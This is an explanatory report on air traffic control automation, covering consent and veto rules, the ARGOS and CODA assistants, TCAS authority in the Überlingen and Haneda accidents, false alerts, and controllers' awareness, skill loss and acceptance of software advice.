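Which default is safer depends partly on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose the software makes 1,000 proposals, ten of them unsafe, and the controller is too busy to look at a random 5%. A consent rule, which requires the controller's approval, would leave about 50 good proposals unanswered. A veto rule, which lets a proposal proceed unless the controller objects, would let through one unsafe clearance in every 2,000 proposals. The veto rule fails less often in this example, but its failures may be more dangerous. After an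 unanswered proposal, the controller, a colleague or a conflict alert may still catch the problem, whereas an unsafe clearance creates a danger that nobody expects. The missed proposals would not be random either, because controllers are busiest in dense traffic, where a wrong descent is most likely to bring an aircraft into conflict with another.

In a third arrangement, software handles routine flights and the controller handles the rest. The controller no longer has to judge each instruction, but must know which flights the software is handling, what they will do near the controller's own aircraft, and how to take one back. The controller has no regular deadline, and the software carries on if the controller does nothing. The controller has little time, however, when the software hands back a flight it cannot handle.

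### Routine flights for ARGOS

Maastricht has chosen to divide the work by flight. Hendrickx compares two ways to reach full automation. The first is to hand over more and more functions for all traffic, which leads through a stage in which software makes most decisions and controllers mainly monitor it. The second avoids that stage by fully automating a narrow set of simple situations and then widening the set. Maastricht chose the second. ARGOS would eventually keep aircraft apart by itself in basic situations and support the controller's decisions in complex ones.

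It makes sense to avoid the monitoring stage because, as Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues note, people who monitor automation are often slow to see that they need to intervene, and then need more time to understand the situation. The developers also argue that controllers would have less routine work and more time for difficult problems.

If ARGOS sends clearances by itself, it also has to check that crews follow them. The plan is to do this using the selected altitude and flight path that the aircraft sends to the ground. These checks would partly replace the readback.

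Routine flights are hard to separate from the rest because they share the same airspace. If ARGOS is responsible for flight A and the controller for flight B, each might wait for the other to act, or both might descend their aircraft to the same level. ARGOS could always move its own aircraft and treat B's path as fixed, but then the controller could not change B's level unless ARGOS took the change into account. The controller could instead take over A as soon as the two flights conflict, but would then receive an unfamiliar aircraft just as it became a problem.

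The number of possible conflicts of this kind grows quickly with traffic. Four aircraft in the sector, two on each side, form four mixed pairs, while 20 aircraft, ten on each side, form 100. Night traffic, EUROCONTROL's example of when ARGOS might act alone, is therefore a sensible place to start.

The European research programme's *Automation roadmap* (SESAR JU) describes a supervisor role that gives the controller more control over the division of traffic. The controller chooses which aircraft the automation guides and can override it, for instance because of information the software does not have. The controller can therefore keep a flight that looks routine but whose pilot sounds unsure. However, sorting the traffic takes up the controller's time.

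Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have tested a digital controller that performs some tasks alone and agrees with its human partner on how to divide the work. In simulations, these teams handled up to 25% more traffic than the sector's defined maximum, according to Military Aerospace's *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* (2026). But the extra traffic could make it harder to override the machine. If a sector's limit is 16 aircraft and the team is handling 20, a controller who switched the software off would have four more aircraft than the limit allows, which might not be safe.

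### CODA: delegating the small tasks

CODA, a European research project, gives the machine no role in separating aircraft. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir et al., 2026) describes a digital assistant that takes on minor tasks when the controller is busy. The researchers work at ENAC, the French civil aviation university, and NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre.

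Tasks that may pass to CODA include handling transponder code changes, assigning a standard arrival route and preparing a handover to the next sector. A task qualifies only if it has no direct effect on separation, has limited consequences, and stays visible and reversible. Its purpose also matters. CODA may help with a speed change that smooths the flow of traffic, but a speed change that keeps two aircraft apart is the controller's task. CODA cannot take over any flight in a detected or suspected conflict.

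The assistant has three modes:

- In Manual, it monitors and informs, and the controller assigns every task.
- In Proactive-Light, it proposes to take over a task and waits for approval.
- In Proactive-Strong, it takes over a task and notifies the controller, who has a short time to veto the change.

CODA selects the mode from the traffic, the number of pending tasks and the controller's mental state, which sensors estimate from physiological signals and behaviour. It rates each factor as 1, 2 or 3, both now and in the near future, and combines the two ratings:

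S = w₁ × current rating + w₂ × predicted rating

The two weights add up to 1. If they are equal, traffic that is medium now (2) but likely to become high (3) has a score of 2.5. CODA takes the highest of the three scores and moves up a mode if that score stays above a threshold for long enough. The threshold for moving back down is lower, so the mode doesn't keep switching when the score hovers around one value.

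The controller can reject a proposal, veto a takeover, reclaim a task or return to Manual. However, when the controller is under most strain, and therefore least likely to notice a mistake in time, CODA no longer needs approval and acts unless the controller vetoes it. This is acceptable because only certain tasks qualify, and a wrongly prepared handover is much easier to correct than a wrong descent. The same rule would be hard to defend for keeping aircraft separated.

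CODA may enter Proactive-Strong only while the mental-state estimate is reliable, and it drops back to a lower mode if the estimate fails. This keeps it from acting on bad data, but a loose sensor could send tasks back to the controller at the busiest moment.

Veyrié and colleagues developed the design in three workshops with en route controllers in Toulouse. The controllers wanted to see what CODA was doing without having to monitor yet another system. After their feedback, the designers removed a column for unassigned tasks, leaving one for the controller and one for CODA. They also kept explanations short, covering what has changed, which flight it affects, why, what happens next and what the controller can do about it.

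To adjust the thresholds, the researchers also collected 215 judgments from project partners, students and controllers about when automation should increase or decrease. The workshops tested whether controllers found the design understandable and plausible, but did not measure workload, awareness or reaction times, so it is still uncertain whether a busy controller would use the veto when needed.

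### A machine that outranks the controller

For decades, TCAS has had more authority than any of these systems. It locates nearby aircraft from their transponder signals, without ground equipment. It first issues a traffic advisory, which helps the crew look for the other aircraft. The ACAS II Bulletin reminds pilots that they must not manoeuvre on that warning alone, and they must keep following the controller's instructions. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory to climb or descend, which allows the crew to deviate from their clearance.

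When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The controller has no part in this exchange. If one pilot follows a contradictory instruction from the ground, the aircraft may both climb or both descend, as happened over southern Germany in 2002. *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* describes the collision avoidance logic in such cases as "completely negated".

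### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late that evening, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near the town of Überlingen. The Zurich centre, run by the Swiss company Skyguide, was responsible for both. One controller was working two positions while a colleague rested, and was also handling a delayed Airbus bound for Friedrichshafen.

Technicians were working on the centre's systems that night. Skyguide confirmed that its short-term conflict alert had gone down for maintenance at about 11 p.m., according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era*. The German accident bureau, the BFU, later found that the visual warning was unavailable but an audible one still worked. The main telephone system was also out of service, and the backup was faulty. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision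 and tried to call Zurich but could not get through.

The following sequence comes from the investigation set out in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both aircraft. |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew comply, while the Tupolev's crew continue to descend. |
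| 32 | The audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody there notices it. |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev and gives the wrong direction for the other aircraft. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report by radio that they are descending on a TCAS command. |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to increase its climb. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died, and a Swiss court later convicted four Skyguide employees.

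In the Tupolev's cockpit, one crew member pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The crew did not tell Zurich about the advisory. The controller saw the Tupolev descending, believed the conflict was over and turned back to the Airbus.

Johnson's (2004) *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* reconstructs the timeline from the viewpoints of both crews and the controller, which helps explain why nobody stopped the sequence. The controller knew about the instruction but not the advisory. The Boeing's crew knew about their own advisory but not that the Tupolev was disobeying its own. Only the Tupolev's crew knew of both orders, and they had less than a minute to choose between them.

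Their training and manuals did not make clear which instruction to follow. The BFU found that the rules on TCAS were inconsistent, incomplete and partly contradictory. Guidance from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, did warn against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, as ICAO pointed out in a letter to national authorities. But the crew also had an urgent order from the controller, whose orders they normally followed. The Boeing's crew were the only party to escape criticism, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

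### The rule that followed

In 2003 ICAO made explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller. European rules require an immediate response unless it would endanger the aircraft. Some manuals could give crews the impression that they could disregard TCAS if they saw the other aircraft, so an EASA safety bulletin adds that the rule also applies in clear weather. Pilots still have final responsibility for avoiding a collision under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*.

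Under UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, a controller who hears that a crew has an advisory must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew report that they are clear of the conflict. The controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre once the aircraft leaves its clearance or the pilot reports the advisory.

A controller's responsibility for separation may end before the controller knows it, and the controller may still issue an instruction in the meantime. The rule then works only if the crew ignore that instruction. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported their collision-avoidance advisory 23 seconds after receiving it. An automatic message to the controller's screen would shorten this delay, although the controller would still have to notice the message.

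Engineers also improved TCAS. Version 7.1, which the 2011 European regulation made compulsory, better detects when one aircraft is not following its advisory and can then reverse the other aircraft's advisory. The Boeing's older software kept issuing advisories to descend while the Tupolev was also descending.

### When consent is a formality

TCAS shows that humans should not have the final say in every situation. With 36 seconds left, two crews and a controller cannot compare their information and agree on a plan. It is safer to settle the order of authority beforehand and train everyone to follow it. This is easier to justify for TCAS than for a system like ARGOS, because TCAS has one narrow task and both aircraft usually carry equipment that coordinates their avoidance manoeuvres.

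Even when a decision belongs to a person, too little time can make their consent meaningless. In the case of A and B, a proposal that arrives four minutes ahead leaves the controller 2 minutes and 16 seconds to decide. One that arrives two minutes ahead leaves 16 seconds, enough to press a button but hardly enough to check the traffic below. Earlier proposals give the controller more time but rest on less certain forecasts. A display could at least show each proposal's deadline, so that the controller knows which to look at first.

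Workload can have the same effect even when each deadline is long. If a proper check takes 40 seconds, 45 proposals an hour take up half of the controller's time, and 90 take up all of it, leaving none for the radio. A centre could limit the number of proposals, or let the software handle small, reversible tasks alone, as CODA would. It could also limit traffic to what the controller can manage without the software, but would then lose some of the extra capacity that the DLR team reported.

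A controller with enough time may still lack the information to refuse the software's suggestion. If the screen shows one suggested descent and a button to accept it, the controller has to search the traffic for alternatives. LORD's display of safe and unsafe actions makes that search easier. EASA's conference paper acknowledges that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

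Designers can also make it safer for the controller not to answer. The software could propose climbs in stages, as NATS teaches its trainees to do to ensure separation, so that the aircraft stay apart even if the controller never answers the second proposal. A busy controller then wouldn't have to accept a proposal just to avoid a conflict.

A centre could test whether its controllers properly assess the software's proposals before accepting them by adding unsafe ones to simulator sessions without warning and counting how many the controllers refuse. If they refused 19 out of 20 in light traffic but only 8 out of 20 at peak load, the software would in practice be making many of the decisions at the busiest times, even though a controller still had to approve them.

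## What alerts and advice do to a controller's awareness

A controller at peak load may approve an unsafe proposal because there is no time to check it, but software can also weaken awareness when there is plenty of time. People who no longer work out solutions themselves tend to notice less of the traffic, remember less of it and take over more slowly when the software fails. Psychologists call this being "out of the loop".

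### What working out a solution teaches

Suppose the software proposes that aircraft A descend 1,000 feet to pass safely below B. A controller who worked out that descent without the software would have searched the airspace under A and found aircraft C, 1,000 feet below the new level. If C's pilot asked to climb two minutes later, this controller would already know that A was in the way. A controller who only accepted the advice may have checked that the descent looked reasonable without noticing C, and would then have to search the airspace before answering the pilot.

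Alerts can have a similar effect on the search for conflicts. *Heading Toward Trusted ATCO-AI Systems*, a review of research on trust in automation by Zhong, Goh and Woo, reports that people look at the underlying information less often when automation does a task than when they do it by hand, and less often still when the automation is more reliable. This can be sensible, because a controller who repeats every check gains little from the software. But it also means that a very reliable tool may leave its users least prepared for the rare occasions when it misses something.

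Taking over from the software also takes time. At two seconds per label, a controller with 15 aircraft on the screen needs 30 seconds just to read the labels. The 15 aircraft form 105 pairs, any of which could be in conflict. A controller who has followed the traffic has already ruled out most of these pairs, while one who has relied on the software has to start from the beginning.

### How researchers measure awareness

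Researchers can ask controllers how aware they felt, but people cannot report an aircraft they never noticed. Experiments therefore use more objective methods.

In the best-known test of situation awareness, which Mica Endsley developed, researchers stop the simulator without warning, blank the screen and ask the controller questions, such as what altitude a flight is at, whether it has reached its cleared level, and which aircraft it will conflict with in the next five minutes. The score is the share of correct answers. A drawback is that the answers depend on memory, and a controller who can read an altitude from a label in half a second has little reason to memorise it.

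Another method leaves the traffic running and the screen visible. The controller receives a signal that a question is waiting, accepts the question when ready and then answers it. A long delay before accepting suggests a high workload, while a long delay before answering suggests that the controller did not know the answer or where to find it. The questions can distort the result, though, because asking whether two flights will conflict may draw attention to a conflict the controller had overlooked.

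Eye tracking records where controllers look without asking them questions. In one simulation with two-person sector teams, the planning controller looked less at the radar and more at the decision tool's display when there was more automation, while heavier traffic drew attention back to the radar. More automation also lowered situational awareness and raised workload. Yet when expert observers saw any difference in performance, they rated it better with more automation. The controllers may have managed the traffic well while the tool worked but been less ready to manage without it. Eye tracking cannot show whether this was so, because a person can look at a label without taking in the altitude.

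The most direct test of a controller's awareness is a planted failure, in which the software works normally for a long time and then misses a conflict or gives bad advice. Researchers record whether the controller notices and how quickly. Failures have to be rare to be realistic, so each participant may face only one, which makes small experiments hard to interpret. If all 14 controllers in an experiment noticed the failure, the researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 19% of controllers would miss it.

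Brain recordings can measure workload without interrupting anyone. Zhong and colleagues describe a study in which a measure based on the brain's electrical signals correlated with people's own workload ratings at 0.67 to 0.81. But workload is different from awareness. A controller can be relaxed because the traffic is under control or because they haven't noticed a problem.

### Conflict aids that work, and ones that fail

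*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) tested both sides of this problem with experienced, fully qualified controllers. The simulated traffic followed "Free Flight", in which pilots and controllers share decisions about routes and separation. A conventional decision aid, with no modern AI, helped the controllers find conflicts.

In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it. A single conflict cannot show how often such failures would happen, but the result fits the explanation that people search less carefully when they expect software to search for them.

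An aid can make controllers worse at catching its failures and still reduce the total number of missed conflicts. Suppose controllers working alone detect 95 of every 100 conflicts. An aid detects 99, but the controllers have become so used to it that they catch only half of the conflicts it misses. Together they detect 99.5 on average. If the aid detected only 90, the controllers would catch half of the other ten, for a total of 95, the same as without the aid. With a less reliable aid, they would do better alone. This calculation assumes that controllers respond to every correct alert and that the conflicts the aid misses are no harder to detect than the rest. In practice, the aid may miss unusual conflicts that people also find difficult.

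According to the summary in *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, an earlier experiment by the same researchers had 14 certified controllers sometimes control the aircraft and sometimes only watch, in both moderate and heavy traffic. In heavy traffic, they took almost twice as long to detect a conflict when they were watching. This supports Maastricht's decision to avoid a stage in which controllers mainly monitor ARGOS.

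Automation that leaves the controller in charge of conflicts can have the opposite effect. In a simulation with eight retired controllers, adding aircraft significantly reduced conflict detection only when the controllers had no automated help with routine tasks. Eight people are too few to rule out a decline with automated help, but controllers with fewer routine tasks plausibly have more time to look for conflicts.

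The newest results from controllers also show benefits. *Cognitive Resilience and Human-AI Teaming in Air Traffic Control* (Torsi, Bonelli and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary simulations of CODA, the assistant that takes over tasks when a controller is busy. Controllers felt a significantly lower workload in dense traffic and detected conflicts sooner than without CODA. The paper does not give the size of either effect or the number of controllers. It also lists keeping aircraft apart among the duties CODA could relieve. The 2026 design excludes that duty, so the results may not apply to the current version.

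The CODA results agree with Metzger and Parasuraman's first experiment, in which a working aid helped. They do not test the second experiment's finding, because Torsi and colleagues report no planted failure. Recent research therefore supports the claim that assistance can reduce workload, but it adds much less evidence about what happens when an AI adviser is wrong.

### Why a good alarm is usually false

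An alert can also fail because the controller has learned to ignore it. As with the readback checker, most alerts can be false even if the software is accurate, because real conflicts are rare.

Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 is a true conflict. The software catches 99% of true conflicts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless encounters. In 100,000 encounters, the controller would see:

| | Number | Alerts |
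|---|---|---|
| True conflicts | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless encounters | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,098 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts are true, or about 9%, although the software is right about 99% of encounters.

Designers can change this by moving the threshold for an alert, but every change has a drawback. Suppose the software predicts how far apart two aircraft will pass, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 miles. The table compares a real conflict, in which the aircraft will pass 4 miles apart, with a harmless encounter at 8 miles.

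| Alert if the predicted distance is below | Chance of an alert for the real conflict | Chance of an alert for the harmless encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 miles | 75% | 2% |
| 6 miles | 91% | 9% |
| 7 miles | 98% | 25% |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 miles would reduce the chance of missing the conflict from 25% to 2% but raise the chance of a false alert from 2% to 25%. Better predictions would keep both low. If the standard deviation fell to 1 mile, a 6-mile threshold would catch 98% of such conflicts and flag only 2% of the harmless encounters.

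The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let p be the probability that an encounter is a true conflict, M the cost of missing one and F the cost of a false alert. Staying silent has an expected cost of pM, and an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. The software should therefore issue an alert when

p > F/(F + M)

If missing a conflict is 1,000 times as bad as a false alert, the software should issue an alert whenever the probability of a conflict is above about 0.1%. Designers who reason this way will accept many false alerts.

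This argument's weakness is that it treats F as fixed. A few false alerts waste a few seconds each, but after hundreds, controllers can learn to respond slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. If a more sensitive setting raised detection from 99% to 99.9% but reduced the share of alerts that controllers acted on from 95% to 80%, they would act on about 80% of all conflicts instead of 94%, and the alarm would prevent fewer collisions.

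### False alerts in working control centres

In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in American en route centres and 44% in terminal facilities were nuisances. For en route warnings that an aircraft was too low, the estimate was 91%. An alert can be a nuisance even when nothing is faulty, for example if a climbing aircraft is about to level off as instructed.

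The researchers based their estimates on how long alerts lasted and how often and when controllers responded. This method is practical for large amounts of data, but when a controller doesn't respond, the alert may have been unnecessary or the controller may have ignored a real problem.

In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the cry-wolf effect in radar data from five American facilities. For each of 497 conflict alerts, they judged whether the alert was true and checked whether an aircraft changed course and how soon. Of these alerts, 47% were false, but facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed responses, slower responses to true alerts, or more losses of separation.

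Controllers often acted before the alert came on, which probably explains much of the result. They were finding the conflicts themselves, so they did not need to trust the alert. Five facilities are also too few to rule out a modest effect. The finding is reassuring about conventional alerts that back up an attentive controller, but it may not apply to controllers who depend on software to find conflicts.

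False alerts can also be much more common than in the American data. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 short-term conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them (99.4%) to be false. The other two amount to about one true alert every five and a half months for the whole system, so an individual controller could easily go years without seeing one. The paper warns that controllers may disregard other alarms too if all the alarms make the same sound.

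### Haneda: a warning for 67 seconds

On 2 January 2024, a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 landing at Tokyo's Haneda Airport hit a Japan Coast Guard aircraft that had stopped on the runway. Five of the six people on the coast guard aircraft died, and all 379 people on the airliner escaped. The tower's runway monitoring system displayed a warning for the 67 seconds before the collision.

According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's first interim report (2024), the tower controller cleared the airliner to land at 17:44:56. Eighteen seconds later, the controller told the coast guard crew, "Number one, taxi to holding point C5," meaning that they were first in line to depart and should stop before the runway. The crew repeated the instruction correctly but understood it as permission to enter the runway. They had switched to the tower's frequency after the controller gave the landing clearance,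 so they did not hear it.

The tower controller heard a correct readback and saw the coast guard aircraft turn towards the holding point. At 17:46:11, a colleague at the radar facility asked to reduce the spacing between later arrivals. The tower controller looked down at the surface display to see how many departures were coming, and refused the request. Meanwhile, at 17:46:13, the coast guard aircraft crossed the holding line.

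The warning came on seven seconds later. The runway turned yellow on the surface display and the labels of the two aircraft changed colour, but there was no sound. The system could show warnings at 14 places in the tower, including the tower and ground controllers' consoles and a large monitor. By then the tower controller was looking at a taxiway where one aircraft had stopped behind another. The controller remembered that two airliners had touched at Haneda about six months earlier and was considering moving one of the queued aircraft forward.

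At 17:47:12, a departure controller at the radar facility asked what was happening with the airliner. The departure controller had seen the coast guard aircraft on the runway, using another surface display, and expected the airliner to abandon its landing, but did not mention the aircraft on the runway when asking. The tower controller looked at the airliner, saw a normal approach and did not understand the reason for the question. The two aircraft collided 15 seconds later.

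The warning system had a history of false alerts. It was designed to warn if an aircraft was past the holding line and an arrival was due to reach the start of the runway within 48 seconds. Designers had added a safety margin to allow for errors in the position data, so a warning could appear when the runway was clear. Warnings could also appear during normal operations that posed no danger.

The tower controller told investigators that the system was hard to rely on because of these false warnings and the lack of sound. The ground controller also considered it ineffective, and the coordinator did not normally expect to act on a warning. None of the three recalled seeing the warning before the collision, so it is unclear whether anyone looked at it and dismissed it or whether they had stopped paying attention to that part of the display.

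The tower had used the system since fiscal 2010, but it had no rules on how to respond to a warning, no formal training and no materials explaining why warnings appeared. Three people in the tower had all learned to discount the warnings, so the way their employer introduced and managed the system is probably a larger part of the explanation than one person's carelessness. The Japan News editorial *Aircraft Collision at Haneda Airport* (2026) accused the controller of neglecting the duty to keep take-offs and landings safe, which the controller did have.

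The Japan Transport Safety Board is examining that possibility. Its second interim report (2025), published on 25 December, compares the runway system with the conflict alert involved in a near-collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft in 2001. Controllers at the time had no rules for responding to that alert either, and nobody had taught them that it might not work as designed. The board is also studying whether the aviation bureau listened to controllers' complaints and improved the runway system after introducing it, and how a tower can make better use of what other controllers notice. Haneda had a separate monitoring position, but it normally covered runway A, and the accident happened on runway C.

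### What Japan changed

Soon after the accident, Haneda assigned an additional controller to watch the radar display constantly, according to JANS (2024), Japan's air navigation service. In June 2024, a government panel proposed adding a sound to the warning (ABC News, *Japanese government panel proposes air traffic control measures to boost safety*). The sound came into use on 31 October, and the aviation authorities then withdrew the additional controller, according to a progress list from MLIT, the transport ministry.

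A sound can reach a controller who is looking elsewhere, but a person watching the display could also judge whether a warning was real and say, "There is an aircraft on the runway." If the system still gives as many false warnings as before, controllers could learn to ignore the sound too.

Japan planned to deal with this by adding a separate alarm for imminent danger. According to MLIT's December 2024 list, the alarm would start in fiscal 2025, after adjustments at each airport. New Chitose Airport, where the defence ministry runs the tower, had already used three sounds for different levels of danger since 2013.

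Japan's *Updates of Measures to Prevent Runway Incursions* (2026), a paper for a regional aviation conference in September, says the country has strengthened runway alerts at its major airports, but does not mention the imminent-danger alarm specifically. Japan also created a coordinator position to improve awareness of arrivals and departures, and assigned 56 controllers to it at seven airports. It plans to install more runway status lights, like those at LaGuardia. Vehicles that approach runways at Japan's major airports have had to carry position transmitters since 31 March 2026, nine days after the LaGuardia collision. The safety board's investigation was still under way in September.

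### Losing skills over months and years

A controller who has lost track of the traffic can recover by studying it for a minute or two, but may still be unable to solve a difficult conflict quickly if they have stopped practising. Torsi and colleagues warn that accepting AI suggestions uncritically can erode skills over the long term, but they do not measure how much skill controllers lose or how fast.

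The risk of losing skill depends on how often controllers use the tool and for which conflicts. If a controller handles 20 conflicts in a shift and software proposes a solution to all of them, the controller may get no practice at devising one. If it proposes solutions to only five, the other 15 may be enough to maintain the skill. If ARGOS eventually handles routine flights and leaves the complex ones to people, controllers will keep practising difficult decisions but may get slower at simple ones. After a failure, they would have to make many simple decisions quickly.

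Trainees who have always had a tool's advice may never learn to work without it, though experienced controllers may remember how. A centre could therefore see few problems in the first years after introducing a tool, while most of its staff still have the old skills, and more as those staff retire.

To find out how alerts and advice affect controllers' awareness, a centre would need to test controllers without the tool before introducing it, then repeat the tests every few months with similar traffic. It should record how long controllers take to find conflicts and whether their solutions keep aircraft separated.

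### Ways to keep controllers in practice

The obvious remedy is regular practice without the tool. In a simulator, controllers can work in heavy traffic and face a sudden software failure without endangering anyone. Instructors need to vary the sessions, because a controller who expects the software to fail after 20 minutes will watch it more closely than in a normal shift.

Practice also takes controllers away from live traffic. If each of the FAA's roughly 11,000 certified controllers practised for 20 hours a year, the total would be 220,000 hours, or the work of about 130 full-time controllers at 1,700 hours each. That would be a noticeable loss for an agency already short of controllers. A centre could start with half its controllers and compare how quickly each group takes over after a planted failure. This would show whether 20 hours was enough, or more than necessary.

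Adaptive automation, such as CODA, has better experimental support as a way to reduce workload. Zhong and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Aricò and others, who estimated controllers' workload from their brain signals during simulated traffic. When the estimate was high, the software gave extra help, such as highlighting the aircraft that was calling. The controllers had a lower workload and responded faster, especially in difficult traffic.

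That type of help makes an aircraft easier to find but leaves the decision to the controller, so it should do little harm to decision-making skills. Another simulation supports this distinction, as participants controlled traffic better by hand if the automation had previously been gathering or analysing information for them. Adaptive systems that also make decisions could be riskier because they would return the work to the controller in quiet periods and take it away in busy ones. The controller would then practise mainly on easy traffic but might have to take over when it was heavy.

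Software could also prompt the controller for a plan before showing its own. The controller would have to look for aircraft C before seeing the proposed descent, which should preserve both awareness and skill. This approach is supported more by reasoning about how it would work than by trials with controllers, and it takes time. If a controller has 2 minutes and 16 seconds to resolve the conflict between A and B, spending 40 seconds on a plan is reasonable, but if only 16 seconds remain, the software should show its advice immediately. It could prompt for a plan in, say, one conflict out of ten, and only when there is enough time. Researchers could then test whether controllers who are sometimes prompted catch more planted errors than colleagues who always see the advice first.

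Another option is to keep a simple display that highlights conflicts alongside the software that proposes solutions. In an experiment with 192 participants, some had automation that resolved conflicts, while others also had a tool that highlighted them. The automation failed once, and when the failure affected only conflict resolution, participants with both tools noticed it 23.6 seconds sooner than those without highlighting, and fewer missed it. Experiments of this size usually rely on people who are not licensed controllers, so the benefit may differ in a control centre. It would also disappear if both tools relied on the same wrong data.

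## Why controllers accept or reject advice

A controller who has followed the traffic closely can still reject good advice or accept bad advice. If the software proposes descending aircraft A to avoid B, the controller may reject the descent, even though it would work, because they prefer to turn B. On a busier day, the same controller may accept a descent after a glance and miss aircraft C below.

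### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a tool, and reliance is the act of following its advice. Zhong and colleagues cite a common definition in which people trust an agent if they expect it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Controllers can distrust a tool and still follow its advice because they have no time to think of an alternative. Metzger and Parasuraman tested a reliable conflict aid that helped controllers, but the controllers did not rate their trust in it highly.

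What a control centre needs is calibrated reliance, which means that controllers follow advice when it is right and refuse it when it is wrong. The acceptance rate does not measure this. Suppose software gives 100 advisories, of which 90 are safe and ten are unsafe:

| How the controller responds | Safe advisories accepted | Unsafe advisories accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every advisory correctly | 90 | 0 | 90% |
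| Accepts nine in ten at random | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Refuses only manoeuvres that look unusual | 80 | 10 | 90% |
| Refuses whenever in doubt | 70 | 0 | 70% |

Three of these controllers have the same acceptance rate, but two of them accept nearly all the unsafe advice. The controller with the lowest rate accepts none of it, but also rejects 20 good proposals. A centre can tell which controllers catch unsafe advice only if it knows which advisories were unsafe. The main experiments on acceptance did not include deliberately unsafe advice, so they show what makes controllers willing to follow software, but not whether controllers follow it at the right times.

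### Controllers who refused their own solutions

Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014), in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*, examined the effect of conformance, or how closely a machine's solution matches the one the controller would have chosen. Earlier researchers had tried to write software that solved conflicts as controllers do, but could not guarantee a match. Hilburn and colleagues guaranteed it by using recordings of the controllers' own work.

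*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the experiment in detail. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part, with an average of two and a half years' experience. They first resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios, using changes of heading and speed. The researchers then spent two weeks turning the recordings into advisories. When the controllers returned, they saw the same conflicts, which the researchers had disguised by rotating the map and renaming the waypoints.

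This time, the controllers received advisories that they believed came from software. Half repeated the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, and half repeated a colleague's safe but different solution, such as turning the other aircraft. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory, and afterwards said they had not recognised their own solutions.

| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
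|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Traffic affected acceptance as much as resemblance did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. They may have wanted more help when they were busy, but Westin suggests that they may also have checked the advice less thoroughly. The researchers had told the controllers that every advisory would solve the conflict, so accepting quickly was reasonable.

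The most surprising result is that controllers refused a quarter of their own solutions. One possible reason is that people do not always solve the same conflict the same way. But controllers refused only 43% of their colleagues' solutions, which differed from their own by design. If they refused their own old solutions at the same rate whenever their preference had changed, that preference would have had to change in about 58% of cases to explain all the refusals.

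Westin later reanalysed how controllers had solved repeated conflicts by hand in this experiment and two smaller ones. They usually kept to the same broad plan, such as passing one aircraft behind the other, but varied the direction and size of the turn. A replay could therefore match a controller's usual plan and still differ from what the controller wanted that day. Some controllers may also have improved with practice and come to think their first solution was poor.

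Another possibility is that the controllers disliked taking advice from a machine. Westin tested this with five experienced controllers, telling them that some advisories came from software and others from a colleague. In questionnaires they slightly preferred the human adviser, but this preference had no clear effect on which advisories they accepted. Five people are too few to rule out a modest bias.

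Whatever the mix of causes, a controller's refusal is weak evidence that the advice was wrong. Software trained to avoid every solution that controllers had rejected would learn to avoid many good ones. Even software that imitated a controller perfectly would probably have well under 100% of its advice accepted.

### MAHALO: personal advice, with and without explanations

The European project MAHALO went further by using machine learning to generate advice and by varying how much the software explained. According to *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, the project expected advice that matched the controller's preference and came with a clear reason to be "perfect AI". It expected unusual advice to seem "stupid" without an explanation but only "peculiar" with one. Explanations should therefore have helped most when the software disagreed with the controller.

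In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report results from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden, after excluding two others because of faulty data. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they returned to supervise software that handled the routine traffic and proposed a new heading when two aircraft were in conflict.

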